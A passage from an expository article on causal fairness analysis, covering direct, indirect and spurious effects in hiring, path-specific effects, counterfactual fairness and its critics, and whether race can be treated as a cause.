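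3. Find the hiring rate for these people if the firm responded to them as members of group a. The decision would be f(a, z, w, U_Y). Since U_Y is independent of the other unobserved factors, neither a person's actual group nor the degree they would have had carries any information about it. The rate is therefore the recorded one, E[Y | A=a, Z=z, W=w].

The last step assumes that the decision a person would receive in one group is independent of the degree they would have had in another. No experiment can check this, as with other claims about individual counterfactuals. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) offers a way to avoid this assumption by splitting a cause into components that an experimenter could set separately, and extends the idea to effects along particular paths. In hiring, one component might be the group stated on an application and another the group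 that shaped the applicant's schooling. Y(a1, W(a0)) is then the decision for someone schooled as a member of group 0 whose application states group 1. An experimenter could in principle arrange this combination.

### A worked example

Suppose another firm's file satisfies all these assumptions.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grew up in the north (Z=1) | 60% | 40% |
| Northerners with a degree (W=1) | 70% | 50% |
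| Southerners with a degree | 50% | 30% |
| Hired, northerners with a degree | 80% | 70% |
| Hired, northerners without a degree | 40% | 30% |
| Hired, southerners with a degree | 60% | 50% |
| Hired, southerners without a degree | 20% | 10% |

The hiring probability starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.1 for members of group 0, by 0.2 for northerners and by 0.4 for graduates. The overall rate in group 0 is

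0.4 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) + 0.6 × (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.568

The first bracket covers southerners and the second covers northerners. To find E[Y(a1, W(a0)) | A=a0], we keep group 0's regions and degrees but use group 1's hiring rates:

0.4 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.6 × (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.468

For E[Y(a1) | A=a0], we also use group 1's degree rates and keep only group 0's regions:

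0.4 × (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) + 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.388

Using group 1's regions as well gives that group's actual rate:

0.6 × (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) + 0.4 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.332

| Hiring rates from | Degree rates from | Regions from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | Group 0 | Group 0 | 0.568 |
| Group 1 | Group 0 | Group 0 | 0.468 |
| Group 1 | Group 1 | Group 0 | 0.388 |
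| Group 1 | Group 1 | Group 1 | 0.332 |

The effects are the differences between neighboring rows. DE is 0.468 − 0.568 = −0.10, IE is 0.468 − 0.388 = 0.08, and SE is 0.388 − 0.332 = 0.056. The gap is −0.10 − 0.08 − 0.056 = −0.236. Group 1 loses 10 points because the firm responds to group membership itself, 8 because fewer of its members have degrees, and 5.6 because fewer come from the north. Of those 5.6 points, 1.6 arise because northerners are more likely to get a degree.

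Removing the gap would not remove these effects. If the firm added 23.6 points to the hiring probability of everyone in group 1, the two rates would match, but the direct effect would become 13.6 points in favor of group 1, and the other two effects would stay the same. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, for linear models with randomly drawn coefficients, the most accurate linear predictor with no gap between groups almost never has direct, indirect and spurious effects of zero.

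### What the three numbers can hide

In the example, each factor adds a fixed amount to the hiring probability, so it doesn't matter whether we change the hiring rates or the degree rates first. Now suppose a degree adds only 20 points for members of group 1 instead of 40. Changing the hiring rates first gives a direct loss of 22.4 points and an indirect loss of 4. Changing the degree rates first gives a direct loss of 18.4 points and an indirect loss of 8. Neither order is more correct, and Plečko and Bareinboim suggest averaging the two.

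Opposite effects in different groups can also cancel out in an average. In lecture slides, Plečko and Bareinboim describe a startup that favors men by 20 points among applicants under 40 and favors women by 20 points among older applicants. The direct effect is zero averaged over all applicants, 3.6 points among women, and 20 points among applicants under 40. All three figures are identifiable under the standard fairness model, so an auditor who finds no average effect can still check each age group.

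The answer also depends on which variables the auditor treats as confounders and which as mediators. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto et al., 2026) applied the model twice to a well-known US census dataset in which women are more likely than men to have a low income. With education as the confounder and working hours as the mediator, the gap was about 19 points, of which the direct effect made up about 16. With family relationship and native country as confounders, and working hours and occupation as mediators, the gap was about 17 points, and 97% of it was spurious.

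Almost all of that spurious effect came from family relationship, which is a poor choice of confounder. Its categories include "husband" and "wife", so it is partly determined by sex. It also violates positivity, because the formula requires an income rate for women recorded as husbands. The direct effect in the simpler analysis should also be interpreted with care, because it includes every path through a mediator that the auditor left out, such as occupation.

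### Business necessity

Someone still has to decide which effects count against the firm. Under disparate impact doctrine, an employer can defend a practice that disadvantages a group by showing that it is a business necessity, as when a job really does require a degree. Plečko and Bareinboim build this defense into their procedure. They treat a nonzero direct effect as evidence of disparate treatment. They treat a nonzero indirect or spurious effect as evidence of disparate impact, unless the mediators (for an indirect effect) or the confounders (for a spurious effect) count as a business necessity.

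In the worked example, the disadvantage the firm must answer for depends on which grounds a court accepts as legitimate, even though the records are the same. It is 10 points if the court accepts both degree and region, 15.6 if it accepts only degree, 18 if it accepts only region, and 23.6 if it accepts neither.

This choice is normative, so data can't settle it. Records might show that graduates do the job better, which is relevant to whether the firm needs them. But someone still has to decide how much better graduates must be to justify an 8-point disadvantage for group 1, and whether an employer should answer for unequal schools. The dispute over department choice at Berkeley was also normative.

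Plečko and Bareinboim give an example in which the choice matters even though there is no gap. A firm hires accountants by a test. Women do better than men of the same age, but they are younger on average, and older candidates do better. These two differences are 14 points each, so they cancel out. This may be acceptable if older women left the profession willingly for other careers, but it may not be if they were driven out. The firm's records would be the same in both cases.

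*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to predictors such as COMPAS. In its example, race and age are allowed to influence the score through prior offenses but not directly. The score must also reproduce the real influence of prior offenses on reoffending, so a developer can't satisfy the definition by ignoring prior offenses. Someone who thinks that police record offenses unequally could reject the influence through prior offenses, and would then judge the same score differently.

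Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate the procedure with 2018 census data on US government employees, among whom men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. The analyst in their example accepts differences due to age, race and nationality, but not those due to marital status, education or type of work. The direct effect is $9,980, with a margin of error of $1,049, and the indirect effect is $5,126, with a margin of $778. Given the analyst's choices, both count as evidence of discrimination. If the analyst had accepted differences due to education and type of work but not marital status, they would have had to divide the indirect effect further.

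### Path-specific effects

A path-specific effect is the change in an outcome when a change in the protected attribute is transmitted only along chosen paths in the causal graph. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) notes that Nabi and Shpitser (2018) and Chiappa (2019) proposed that the effect along every forbidden path should be zero. Whether an auditor can check this depends on which paths are forbidden.

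Suppose sex may affect education, occupation and salary, education may affect occupation and salary, and occupation may affect salary. There are four paths from sex to salary:

- sex → salary
- sex → occupation → salary
- sex → education → salary
- sex → education → occupation → salary

*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) explains which of these effects can be computed from data in a graph of this shape. Even if there are no hidden common causes, an auditor can compute the effect of each of the two paths that avoid education, but only the combined effect of the two that pass through it.

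This matters if a court permits one of the education paths and forbids the other. It might accept that graduates earn more within an occupation, but object that people without degrees are kept out of well-paid occupations. To separate the two paths, we need to know what people would earn if their pay directly reflected the education they would have had as women, while their occupation reflected the education they would have had as men. That requires two values of education for the same person, and records contain only one.

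A numerical example shows how much this leaves undetermined. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women have a degree, and 80% of graduates and 20% of everyone else work in a profession. Graduates in a profession earn $60,000 and all other people earn $40,000. Sex affects earnings only through education, so men earn $49,600 on average, women earn $46,400, and the gap is $3,200.

The records do not show who would have had a degree if they had been the other sex. The following two possibilities fit the records equally well.

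| | Overlapping degrees | Separate degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Would have a degree as either sex | 40% | 0% |
| Would have a degree only as a man | 20% | 60% |
| Would have a degree only as a woman | 0% | 40% |
| Would never have a degree | 40% | 0% |
| Average salary with women's education for pay and men's education for occupation | $46,400 | $41,600 |
| Men's advantage through education → salary | $3,200 | $8,000 |
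| Men's advantage through education → occupation → salary | $0 | −$4,800 |

If the degrees overlap, everyone who would graduate as a woman would also graduate as a man, so 80% of them keep a professional job. If the degrees are separate, only 20% do. The forbidden path either has no effect or favors women by $4,800, and varying amounts of partial overlap give every value in between.

If a degree and a professional job each added a fixed amount to salary, the overlap would not matter and the records would determine both effects. This assumes something about the form of the equations, not just the graph.

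A variable such as education is called a recanting witness because it may take different values on different paths, like a witness who changes their account. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved that, in a graph without hidden variables, a path-specific effect is identified if and only if there is no recanting witness (reported in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, 2018). Total effects are easier to identify. *Identifiability of Causal-based Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2022) notes that every total effect is identified when all the unobserved factors are independent of each other.

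The path sex → occupation → salary does not have this problem, because education can keep a single value while occupation changes. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists the assumptions that identify such an effect: positivity, no hidden common causes between certain variables, and independence between variables in different counterfactual worlds. The auditor also needs a record of education. Otherwise, education is a hidden common cause of occupation and salary, and the analysis can go wrong as it did when the file omitted family wealth.

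### Estimation

When the data has only a few yes-or-no columns, an auditor can fill in the identification formula by counting, but larger files require statistical models. We can illustrate the three common approaches with E[Y(a1, W(a0)) | A=a0], which equals 0.468 in the worked example.

In **plug-in estimation**, the analyst fits a model that predicts hiring from group, region and degree, then applies it to each member of group 0 as if they belonged to group 1. The analyst then averages the predictions, which gives a wrong estimate if the model is wrong.

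**Weighting** uses the actual decisions about members of group 1, but weights people so that the group's mix of regions and degrees matches that of group 0. Northern graduates make up 42% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, so each one in group 1 counts as 2.1 people. Southerners without a degree make up 20% of group 0 and 42% of group 1, so each one in group 1 counts as about 0.48. The weighted hiring rate is again 0.468. Weighting needs no model of hiring, but it becomes unstable when a combination of region and degree is rare in group 1, because a few people receive very large weights.

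**Doubly robust estimation** combines the two. The analyst starts with the plug-in estimate, then adds the weighted average of the model's errors in group 1. Suppose the hiring model predicts 0.332 for everyone in group 1, so the plug-in estimate is also 0.332. The weighted average of the actual decisions is 0.468, so the weighted average error is 0.136, and adding it gives the correct answer, 0.468. If the hiring model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average out to zero and the plug-in estimate is unchanged. The estimate is therefore correct in large samples if either the hiring model or the weights are correct.

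In their slides, Plečko and Bareinboim combine this method with sample splitting, in which the analyst fits the models on one part of the data and computes the estimate on another. This reduces the risk that a flexible model fits noise and biases the result. None of these methods protects against a hidden common cause, because they all estimate the same formula, which would be wrong if there were one.

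### Survival after intensive care

Plečko extends the decomposition to outcomes that take time to occur and uses it to compare the survival of Indigenous and other patients in Australian intensive care units. The data cover 249,958 patients, 10,436 of them Indigenous, admitted to 181 hospitals between January 2023 and July 2024. The confounders are age, sex and the socioeconomic status of the patient's postcode. The mediators describe the patient's condition on admission, including diagnosis and predicted risk of death.

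Many patients in such data are still alive when the records end, so their time of death is unknown. Plečko first uses the recorded variables to estimate each patient's probability of surviving past a given day, then decomposes the difference in that probability between the groups. Repeating this for each day shows how the effects change over time. The method assumes that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, when the records end is unrelated to when the patient dies. This is plausible here because the records end for administrative reasons.

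Non-Indigenous patients had a survival advantage that grew for the first three weeks and then shrank. After day 80, the 95% confidence intervals included zero. An auditor who measured the gap only at six months would find little difference between the groups.

The decomposition shows larger effects that offset each other. Indigenous patients arrived with more chronic and acute illness, and this indirect effect lowered their survival by almost 3 percentage points after day 50 and by more as time went on. This is a large effect, since fewer than 10% of all patients died. The direct effect favored Indigenous patients. The spurious effect did too, probably because they were younger on admission.

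The direct effect is the hardest to interpret because it includes everything about a patient's condition and care that the clinical variables miss. Plečko also names two possible hidden common causes. Genetic variation may be associated with both Indigenous status and susceptibility to disease, and living in a remote area may affect both how ill patients are on admission and how well they do after discharge. Either would violate the standard fairness model, and Plečko does not estimate how much the results would change.

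## Can data show whether one individual was treated fairly?

The effects in the previous section are averages over groups. A rejected applicant usually wants to know something more personal, namely whether the firm would have invited them had they belonged to the other group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turn this question into a condition on predictors. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for all groups a and a′, all recorded characteristics x and all possible predictions y,

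P(Ŷ(a)=y | X=x, A=a) = P(Ŷ(a′)=y | X=x, A=a)

Here X is everything the file records about a person except group and outcome, and Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would receive as a member of group a′. For people in group a with characteristics x, the left side of the equation gives the predictions they actually receive, and the right side gives the predictions they would have received in group a′.

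As in the earlier counterfactuals, changing an applicant's group may also change everything that group affects, including whether the applicant has a degree. Editing the group field or swapping a name in a language model's prompt tests only whether the output changes when that one input changes.

The definition also treats everyone with the same group and recorded characteristics as one case. Plečko and Bareinboim object that this makes it weaker than an individual condition, which would require each person to receive the same prediction in both worlds. Kusner and colleagues considered this stricter version, which differs from their own only if the predictor adds separate random noise in each world. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) dismisses such cases as having no practical use.

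### Computing a counterfactual prediction

Suppose a firm gives applicants a test, and their scores follow the equation X = 60 − 10A + U. U stands for everything else that affects the score. It has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and it is independent of group. The firm's model ignores group and invites anyone who scores at least 70, so it rejects an applicant from group 1 who scored 65. The three steps for finding a counterfactual give the following:

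1. Infer the unobserved factors. Members of group 1 score 50 + U, so this applicant's U is 15.
2. Intervene by setting A=0, which changes the equation for the score to X = 60 + U.
3. Predict. The applicant would have scored 75, and the model would have invited them.

The model is therefore not counterfactually fair, even though it never uses group. A model that added 10 points to every score in group 1 would be counterfactually fair, because it would base each decision on 60 + U, which group does not affect. This model would invite the applicant from group 1 who scored 65 and reject someone from group 0 with the same score. The definition permits this because it compares each person only with their own counterfactual, and these two people have different values of U (15 and 5).

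Kusner and colleagues make the same point with the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but don't drive more aggressively, so an insurer that predicts accidents from color alone will overcharge them. If all the relationships are linear, an ordinary regression on both color and race is counterfactually fair, because it subtracts the influence of race on color and recovers aggressiveness. This stops working if race also affects the outcome, for example through discrimination, because the regression then uses race to predict that effect too. The insurer would instead have to predict accidents from the inferred aggressiveness alone.

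### Three levels of assumption

In the test example, score and group determine U exactly. Real records usually only narrow down its possible values, and how far depends on the analyst's assumptions. Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumption and apply them to a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task is to predict first-year grades from race, sex, college grades and entrance exam scores.

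At level 1, the predictor uses only recorded variables that the protected attribute does not affect. Any such predictor is counterfactually fair, since its inputs would be the same if the person's protected attribute were different. The analyst has to know which variables the attribute affects but does not need any equations. Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex affect both college grades and exam scores in the law school data, so a level 1 predictor has no variables to use.

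At level 2, the analyst assumes an unobserved cause, in this case a student's "knowledge", which affects all three academic measures and is independent of race and sex. The analyst then infers a probability distribution for each student's knowledge and uses it to predict grades.

At level 3, the analyst assumes that each academic measure equals a part due to race and sex plus an individual error term. The analyst then subtracts the first part and uses the remaining error terms as the predictor's inputs.

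| Predictor | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| All variables, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| All variables except race and sex | 0.894 |
| Level 2 (inferred knowledge) | 0.929 |
| Level 3 (error terms) | 0.918 |

The level 3 predictor is more accurate than the level 2 predictor because its stronger assumptions let it extract more information from each record. Both are only 5–6% less accurate than the predictor that uses all the available information.

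Kusner and colleagues also tested whether the first two predictors were counterfactually fair. They fitted the level 2 model to the data, then used it to simulate students with their original race and sex, and again with race or sex changed. Both predictors gave different results when race changed, but changing sex made little difference because sex had only a weak effect on grades and exam scores in the fitted model. The test assumes the level 2 model is true. If "knowledge" is the wrong account of how the scores arose, the simulations are weak evidence of what would have happened to the real students.

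### Two coins

More data would not necessarily fix this, even if it came from perfect experiments. Let group A and an unobserved factor U each be 0 or 1, set by two independent fair coin tosses, and let X be the result of a test, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In model 1, X = U. In model 2, X = 1 exactly when A and U differ.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate in each group | 50% | 50% |
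| Pass rate if everyone belonged to group 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Pass rate if everyone belonged to group 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Applicants whose result depends on their group | None | All |

No survey or experiment on group and test results can distinguish the two models. But if a firm invites everyone who passes the test, its decisions are counterfactually fair in model 1. In model 2, every applicant would have received the opposite decision as a member of the other group.

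The average effect can be zero even when everyone is affected. Kusner and colleagues therefore reject the weaker requirement that P(Ŷ=1 | do(A=a)) be the same for every group, since a predictor could meet it while discriminating against half the population and in favor of the other half. The claim that no such cancellation occurs in practice is also a claim about counterfactuals.

Mixtures of models 1 and 2 also fit the same data, and the share of applicants whose result depends on group can be anywhere from none to all. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) points out that a yes-or-no cause can act on a yes-or-no result in only four ways. Here, an applicant might always pass, never pass, pass only in group 0 or pass only in group 1. The shares of these four types must add up to 100%, which leaves three unknowns, but an experiment measures only two pass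 rates.

Silva uses continuous scores to show what this means for one person. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, and the averages are 60 in group 0 and 50 in group 1, as in the earlier example. Each person has one score they would get in group 0 and another they would get in group 1, and the correlation between the two is ρ. Using the earlier equation means assuming that ρ = 1, because the same U appears in both scores. The rejected applicant in group 1 scored 65, so their score in group 0 would have a mean of 60 + 15ρ and a standard deviation of 10√(1−ρ²).

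| Correlation ρ | Expected score in group 0 | Chance of scoring at least 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 67.5 | 39% |
| 0 | 60 | 16% |

The rows give very different answers to the applicant's complaint, but they all fit the same records and the same experiments. Nobody can measure ρ, because we never observe the same unit, with the same unobserved factors, under two interventions at once. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) makes this point about such models in general.

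### What restores an answer

The safest option is to build the predictor only from variables that group does not affect, as at level 1. The predictor is then fair whatever ρ is, provided the analyst is right about which variables those are. It is also less accurate, because group could have affected most of the useful information about a person, such as schooling and work history.

Otherwise, the analyst has to restrict the form of the equations. Many quantities that are not identified in general become identified under assumptions such as linearity or monotonicity (Bynum, Ranganath and Cho, 2026, *Computational Identifiability*). In the coin example, we could assume that belonging to group 0 never turns a pass into a fail. The share of applicants whose result depends on group would then equal the difference between the two groups' pass rates, which is zero, so only model 1 would remain.

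For continuous scores, a common assumption is that people would keep their rank if their group were different. The applicant who scored 65 is at about the 93rd percentile of group 1, so we assume they would also be at the 93rd percentile of group 0, which gives a score of 75. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) studies a related class of models, in which a variable and its causes together determine the unobserved factor U. This property alone is not enough to identify the counterfactual, since both coin models have it. We also need something like the assumption that a higher U means a better result in both groups.

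Such assumptions can go wrong for the people that counterfactual fairness should protect. Silva discusses an example from Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in which a disability halves the time that someone can study. People with the disability who still apply to law school are probably exceptional, so someone average among them might have been an outstanding applicant without it. A model that preserves rank among applicants would treat that person as average. Silva replies that the analyst can assume that the disability never raises anyone's score. A suitable predictor would then rank an applicant with the disability at least as high as one without it who has the same score. This solution relies on another assumption that the data cannot confirm.

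Bynum and colleagues propose a more practical test. The analyst specifies a probability distribution over possible causal models, then searches for an estimator that is accurate to within a chosen margin with a chosen probability. The test can show whether a small sample is good enough, but the result depends on the initial distribution. An analyst who gave model 2 a probability of zero would find that the coin example has a clear answer. Analysts can instead report a range rather than choose one model.

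### Does it reduce to demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the causal modeling counterfactual fairness requires is largely unnecessary, because demographic parity is a much simpler criterion and nearly equivalent.

Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if group membership is unrelated to the other background causes. Averaging the definition over everyone in group a shows that their predictions would have had the same distribution if they had been in group a′. If group membership is unrelated to the other background causes, actual members of a′ also have this distribution, so the two groups receive the same distribution of predictions.

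Silva accepts this for the simplest causal graph but not in general. The first hiring firm is a counterexample. When invitations depended on region, group had no effect on whether anyone was invited, so the firm was counterfactually fair despite the 24-point gap between its invitation rates.

When group has no such confounders, a predictor that fails demographic parity cannot be counterfactually fair, so demographic parity is a useful test. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* derives the same test for Berkeley but warns that demographic parity can mislead there. For such cases, Kusner and colleagues offer a path-specific version of their definition, which lets the analyst allow gender to influence admission through department choice.

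The second half of the argument is that a trivial modification can make any predictor that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter define the unobserved factor as the prediction itself, so the predictor outputs that factor. Demographic parity makes the factor independent of group, and changing someone's group leaves both the factor and the prediction the same.

Silva objects that defining a quantity does not make it a cause. For the firm that invites everyone who passes the coin-toss test, using Rosenblatt and Witter's construction amounts to declaring that model 1 is true. Adding 10 points to every score in group 1 gives both groups the same distribution and so satisfies demographic parity. This adjustment is counterfactually fair if ρ = 1 but not if ρ = 0.5, because the applicant who scored 65 is invited with an adjusted score of 75 but would have had only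 a 39% chance of an invitation in group 0.

Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that their result lets them choose the causal model, and that demographic parity need not imply counterfactual fairness if someone else specifies the model. This settles most of the dispute, because an auditor who wants to know what would have happened to real applicants cannot choose whichever model makes the predictor fair.

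Rosenblatt and Witter's practical complaint is harder to dismiss. In their experiments, two simple methods for achieving demographic parity did better than three existing methods for counterfactual fairness on accuracy, speed and the fairness measures they used. The simple methods also kept people within each group in their original order, while the existing ones often reordered them. Silva answers that reordering is expected when the data are noisy, and that the comparison misrepresents level 1, one of the existing methods. Rosenblatt and Witter implemented level 1 by removing race and sex and keeping everything else, which is the approach that counterfactual fairness was designed to replace.

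### When a group criterion can stand in

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) identifies conditions under which an auditor can test counterfactual fairness with an ordinary group fairness criterion. The right criterion depends on how the data became biased.

| Source of bias | Example | Equivalent criterion |
|---|---|---|
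| Group affects how the outcome is recorded | Police detect more of the offenses committed by one group | Demographic parity |
| Group and outcome affect who is in the data | Sick people and richer people are more likely to have lab tests | Equalized odds |
| Group and predictors affect who is in the data | A bank's customers differ by group and financial history | Calibration |

In the first case, race affects whether police record an offense but not whether someone commits one. A counterfactually fair predictor uses only the information about a person that race does not affect. Nothing connects that information to race in this graph, so predictions must be independent of race, which is demographic parity. In the second case, the way people enter the data creates an association between group and the information the predictor uses, but only through the outcome. The association disappears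 among people with the same outcome, so the predictor satisfies equalized odds. In the third case, group is associated with the outcome only through that information, so among people with the same prediction, the outcome rate is the same in each group.

Anthis and Veitch tested this by adding each kind of bias to census data with a simulated protected attribute. The gap in the group criterion that matched the bias was always less than half a percentage point, while the gaps in the other two ranged from 8 to 82 points. Because the group criteria generally conflict, this result gives an auditor who knows which kind of bias is present a reason to choose one of them.

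The result also needs three strong assumptions. First, group must have no confounders. Second, the association between group and outcome must be purely spurious, meaning that among people of the same group, all the information the features contain about the outcome comes from the part that group does not affect. This excludes cases where group affects schooling and schooling affects later success. Third, the data must be faithful to the causal graph. Silva's counterexample does not contradict the theorem because adding 10 points to one group's scores makes two effects cancel, which violates faithfulness.

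### The objection from consequences

Even if we could identify counterfactual fairness, enforcing it might have bad results. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, consider a college that can admit a fixed share of its applicants. Its decision-makers all want more graduates, and they place different weights on admitting members of an underrepresented group. The value of admitting an applicant is

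u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | X=x) + λ · (1 if in the underrepresented group, otherwise 0)

where λ is zero or positive and varies between decision-makers. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if all of them prefer some other policy that the college could afford. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that this is true of counterfactually fair policies for almost every distribution of applicants. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, the college could have produced more graduates and admitted more members of the underrepresented group by dropping the constraint.

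In that simulation, counterfactual fairness requires the college to admit applicants by lottery, with the same probability for everyone regardless of test score. Some combination of group and score has the highest chance of admission. Counterfactual fairness requires that applicants with that combination would have had the same average chance in the other group. If they could have had any score there, the average can equal the maximum only if every score in the other group also has the maximum chance. The same argument in the other direction shows that every score in the first group has that chance too.

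This argument depends on how group affects scores. If belonging to group 1 lowers every score by 10 points, an applicant's counterfactual score has only one possible value, and the college can fairly use a cutoff of 70 for group 0 and 60 for group 1. If ρ is 0.5, an applicant could have had any score in the other group, and only a lottery is fair. Assuming a fixed shift therefore makes individual counterfactuals easy to compute and the criterion usable. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic, because race probably affects different people's scores in different ways.

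The general theorem also requires decision-makers to agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group. The values they assign must vary continuously, both across applicants and between each applicant's actual and counterfactual characteristics, which again excludes an exact shift. The theorem concerns these decision-makers' preferences and does not show that every applicant, or every group, would be worse off. Some applicants with low scores would do better in a lottery. The theorem also does not cover anyone who values counterfactual fairness for its own sake and would accept fewer graduates to get it.

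In a reply to critics of counterfactual fairness that does not mention Nilforoshan and colleagues, Silva says the criterion was designed to determine what information a prediction may use. A college could predict applicants' grades in a counterfactually fair way and then consider diversity or other goals when deciding whom to admit. On this view, counterfactual fairness was never meant to guarantee the best allocation of places. This answers the charge that it fails at its own task, but the college's final decisions, which are what affect applicants, might no longer be counterfactually fair.

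Anthis and Veitch reply in part that a predictor that looks less accurate on training data biased by selection may be more accurate in the population the developer cares about. They prove that the best counterfactually fair predictor is the most accurate of all predictors in an unbiased population if the bias came from selection on predictors, or from selection on the outcome that left the outcome's overall frequency unchanged. The proof assumes that the association between group and outcome is purely spurious. It does not apply to the college example, because race affects educational opportunities, which affect preparation and graduation.

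Nilforoshan and colleagues conclude that designers should weigh the consequences of policies directly, which would still require causal estimates of each policy's effects. Silva accepts that consequences matter and describes a business owner who is likely to default because local customers are prejudiced. A counterfactually fair prediction would not count that prejudice against the owner, but a loan could still leave them in debt. Silva suggests that public funds or tax incentives for banks could cover some of the risk, so that the applicant does not have to choose between being refused a loan and taking on all the financial risk created by other people's prejudice.

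## Can race or sex be treated as a cause at all?

Counterfactual fairness and the direct, indirect and spurious effects all involve the decision that a member of one group would have received as a member of the other. So far, the question has been whether data and assumptions determine that decision. Some statisticians and philosophers have a more basic doubt, about whether "had this applicant been of another race" describes anything definite. If it does not, the auditor has no defined quantity to identify or estimate.

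"Changing a person's race" could describe several very different changes. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, recalls a thought experiment in which someone alters a fetus's genes so that the child will belong to another race. That child would grow up to live a different life, and might never apply for the same job. An applicant who was refused a job is presumably asking something narrower, such as whether the employer would have responded differently to the same résumé with another name at the top.

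### A résumé with the name changed

In a test of this kind published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers otherwise similar résumés with stereotypically Black or white names assigned at random, and the names affected how often employers called back. Weinberger reports that they chose the names using birth certificates and a survey. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American names, because survey respondents did not perceive them that way.

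Suppose a similar experiment sends out 10,000 résumés with each kind of name. Employers call back 12% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 8% of those with Black-sounding names. The gap of 4 percentage points has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, and random assignment rules out confounding. The remaining disagreement is over what the gap measures.

### No causation without manipulation

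Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a treatment t on a unit u, compared with a control c, as

Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, but both must be meaningful, so the unit must be able to receive either treatment. A student whose teacher coached her for an exam could have gone without coaching. The effect of coaching on her score is therefore well defined, even if no experiment can measure it.

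Holland argues that attributes such as race and sex are different. If A(u) is a person's group, the outcome under group a exists only for people with A(u)=a, and the outcome under group b only for people with A(u)=b. Nobody has both outcomes, so the difference between them is undefined for everyone. "She did well on the exam because she is a woman" can then mean only that women did better than men on the whole. Holland calls an arrow from an attribute to an outcome "meaningless", which would apply to every arrow from A in the standard fairness model. Holland and the statistician Donald Rubin summed up this position as "no causation without manipulation".

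The manipulation only has to be possible in principle, even if it would be expensive or unethical. The name on a résumé can be manipulated in this sense. On Holland's view, the 4 points are the average effect of the name on employers' responses, and the experiment does not estimate any effect of race. This interpretation is precise, but it does not explain why anyone would run the experiment, since researchers care about these names only because of what employers infer from them.

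According to *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024), other scholars, including Judea Pearl and the economist James Heckman, think an imagined intervention that simply sets a person's race is enough to define an effect. Weinberger takes a position between the two, requiring that race can vary while the applicant's other properties stay fixed. It does not matter whether anyone could make this change, or whether the applicant would still be the same person afterwards. If changing race meant changing everything else too, "race caused the refusal" would be no different from "race is evidence that this is the kind of applicant the firm refuses".

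### Changing what the employer perceives

*Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) keeps the requirement that a cause be manipulable but moves the intervention from the applicant to the decision-maker. In hiring, the treatment is the employer's perception of the applicant's race. An experimenter can change this perception without changing the applicant, and it usually occurs long after the applicant's birth.

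The timing of the treatment matters because holding fixed something the treatment has already affected causes post-treatment bias. If the treatment is birth into a group, almost everything in an applicant's file comes after it. But if the treatment is the employer's first perception of the applicant's race, schooling and work history come before it, so an auditor can hold them fixed. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, notes that entire lawsuits sometimes depend on this distinction.

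*Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (Rahmattalabi and Xiang, 2022) applies the approach to machine learning and discusses a firm whose interviews are biased. Suppose that 60% of men but only 40% of equally qualified women pass the interview, and that a manager then hires half of the people who pass, regardless of sex. An auditor who sets the time of treatment at the manager's decision finds no effect of sex. An auditor who sets it at the start of the interview finds that the firm hires 30% of the men and 20% of the women. Both results are correct, but the first covers only the manager's conduct, while the second also covers the interviewers'. Choosing a later time lets the auditor control for more variables, which makes hidden confounding less likely, but the analysis can no longer detect discrimination that happened earlier.

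In the résumé experiment, the names are meant to change the race employers perceive, but they may not always do so. Suppose 80% of employers infer the intended race from each name and the rest form no impression of race. The whole 4-point gap in callbacks then comes from those 80%, and perceived race changes their callback rate by 4/0.8 = 5 points. This calculation assumes that employers respond to nothing else about the name.

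Rahmattalabi and Xiang add that how the perception is changed is part of the treatment. An employer may react differently to race inferred from a name than to race inferred from a zip code, so an experiment that varies names does not measure the reaction to zip codes. The framework also assumes that one applicant's treatment does not affect another's outcome. This may not hold, since a recruiter who has just seen three exceptional women might think better of the fourth, or might feel that the next hire should be a man.

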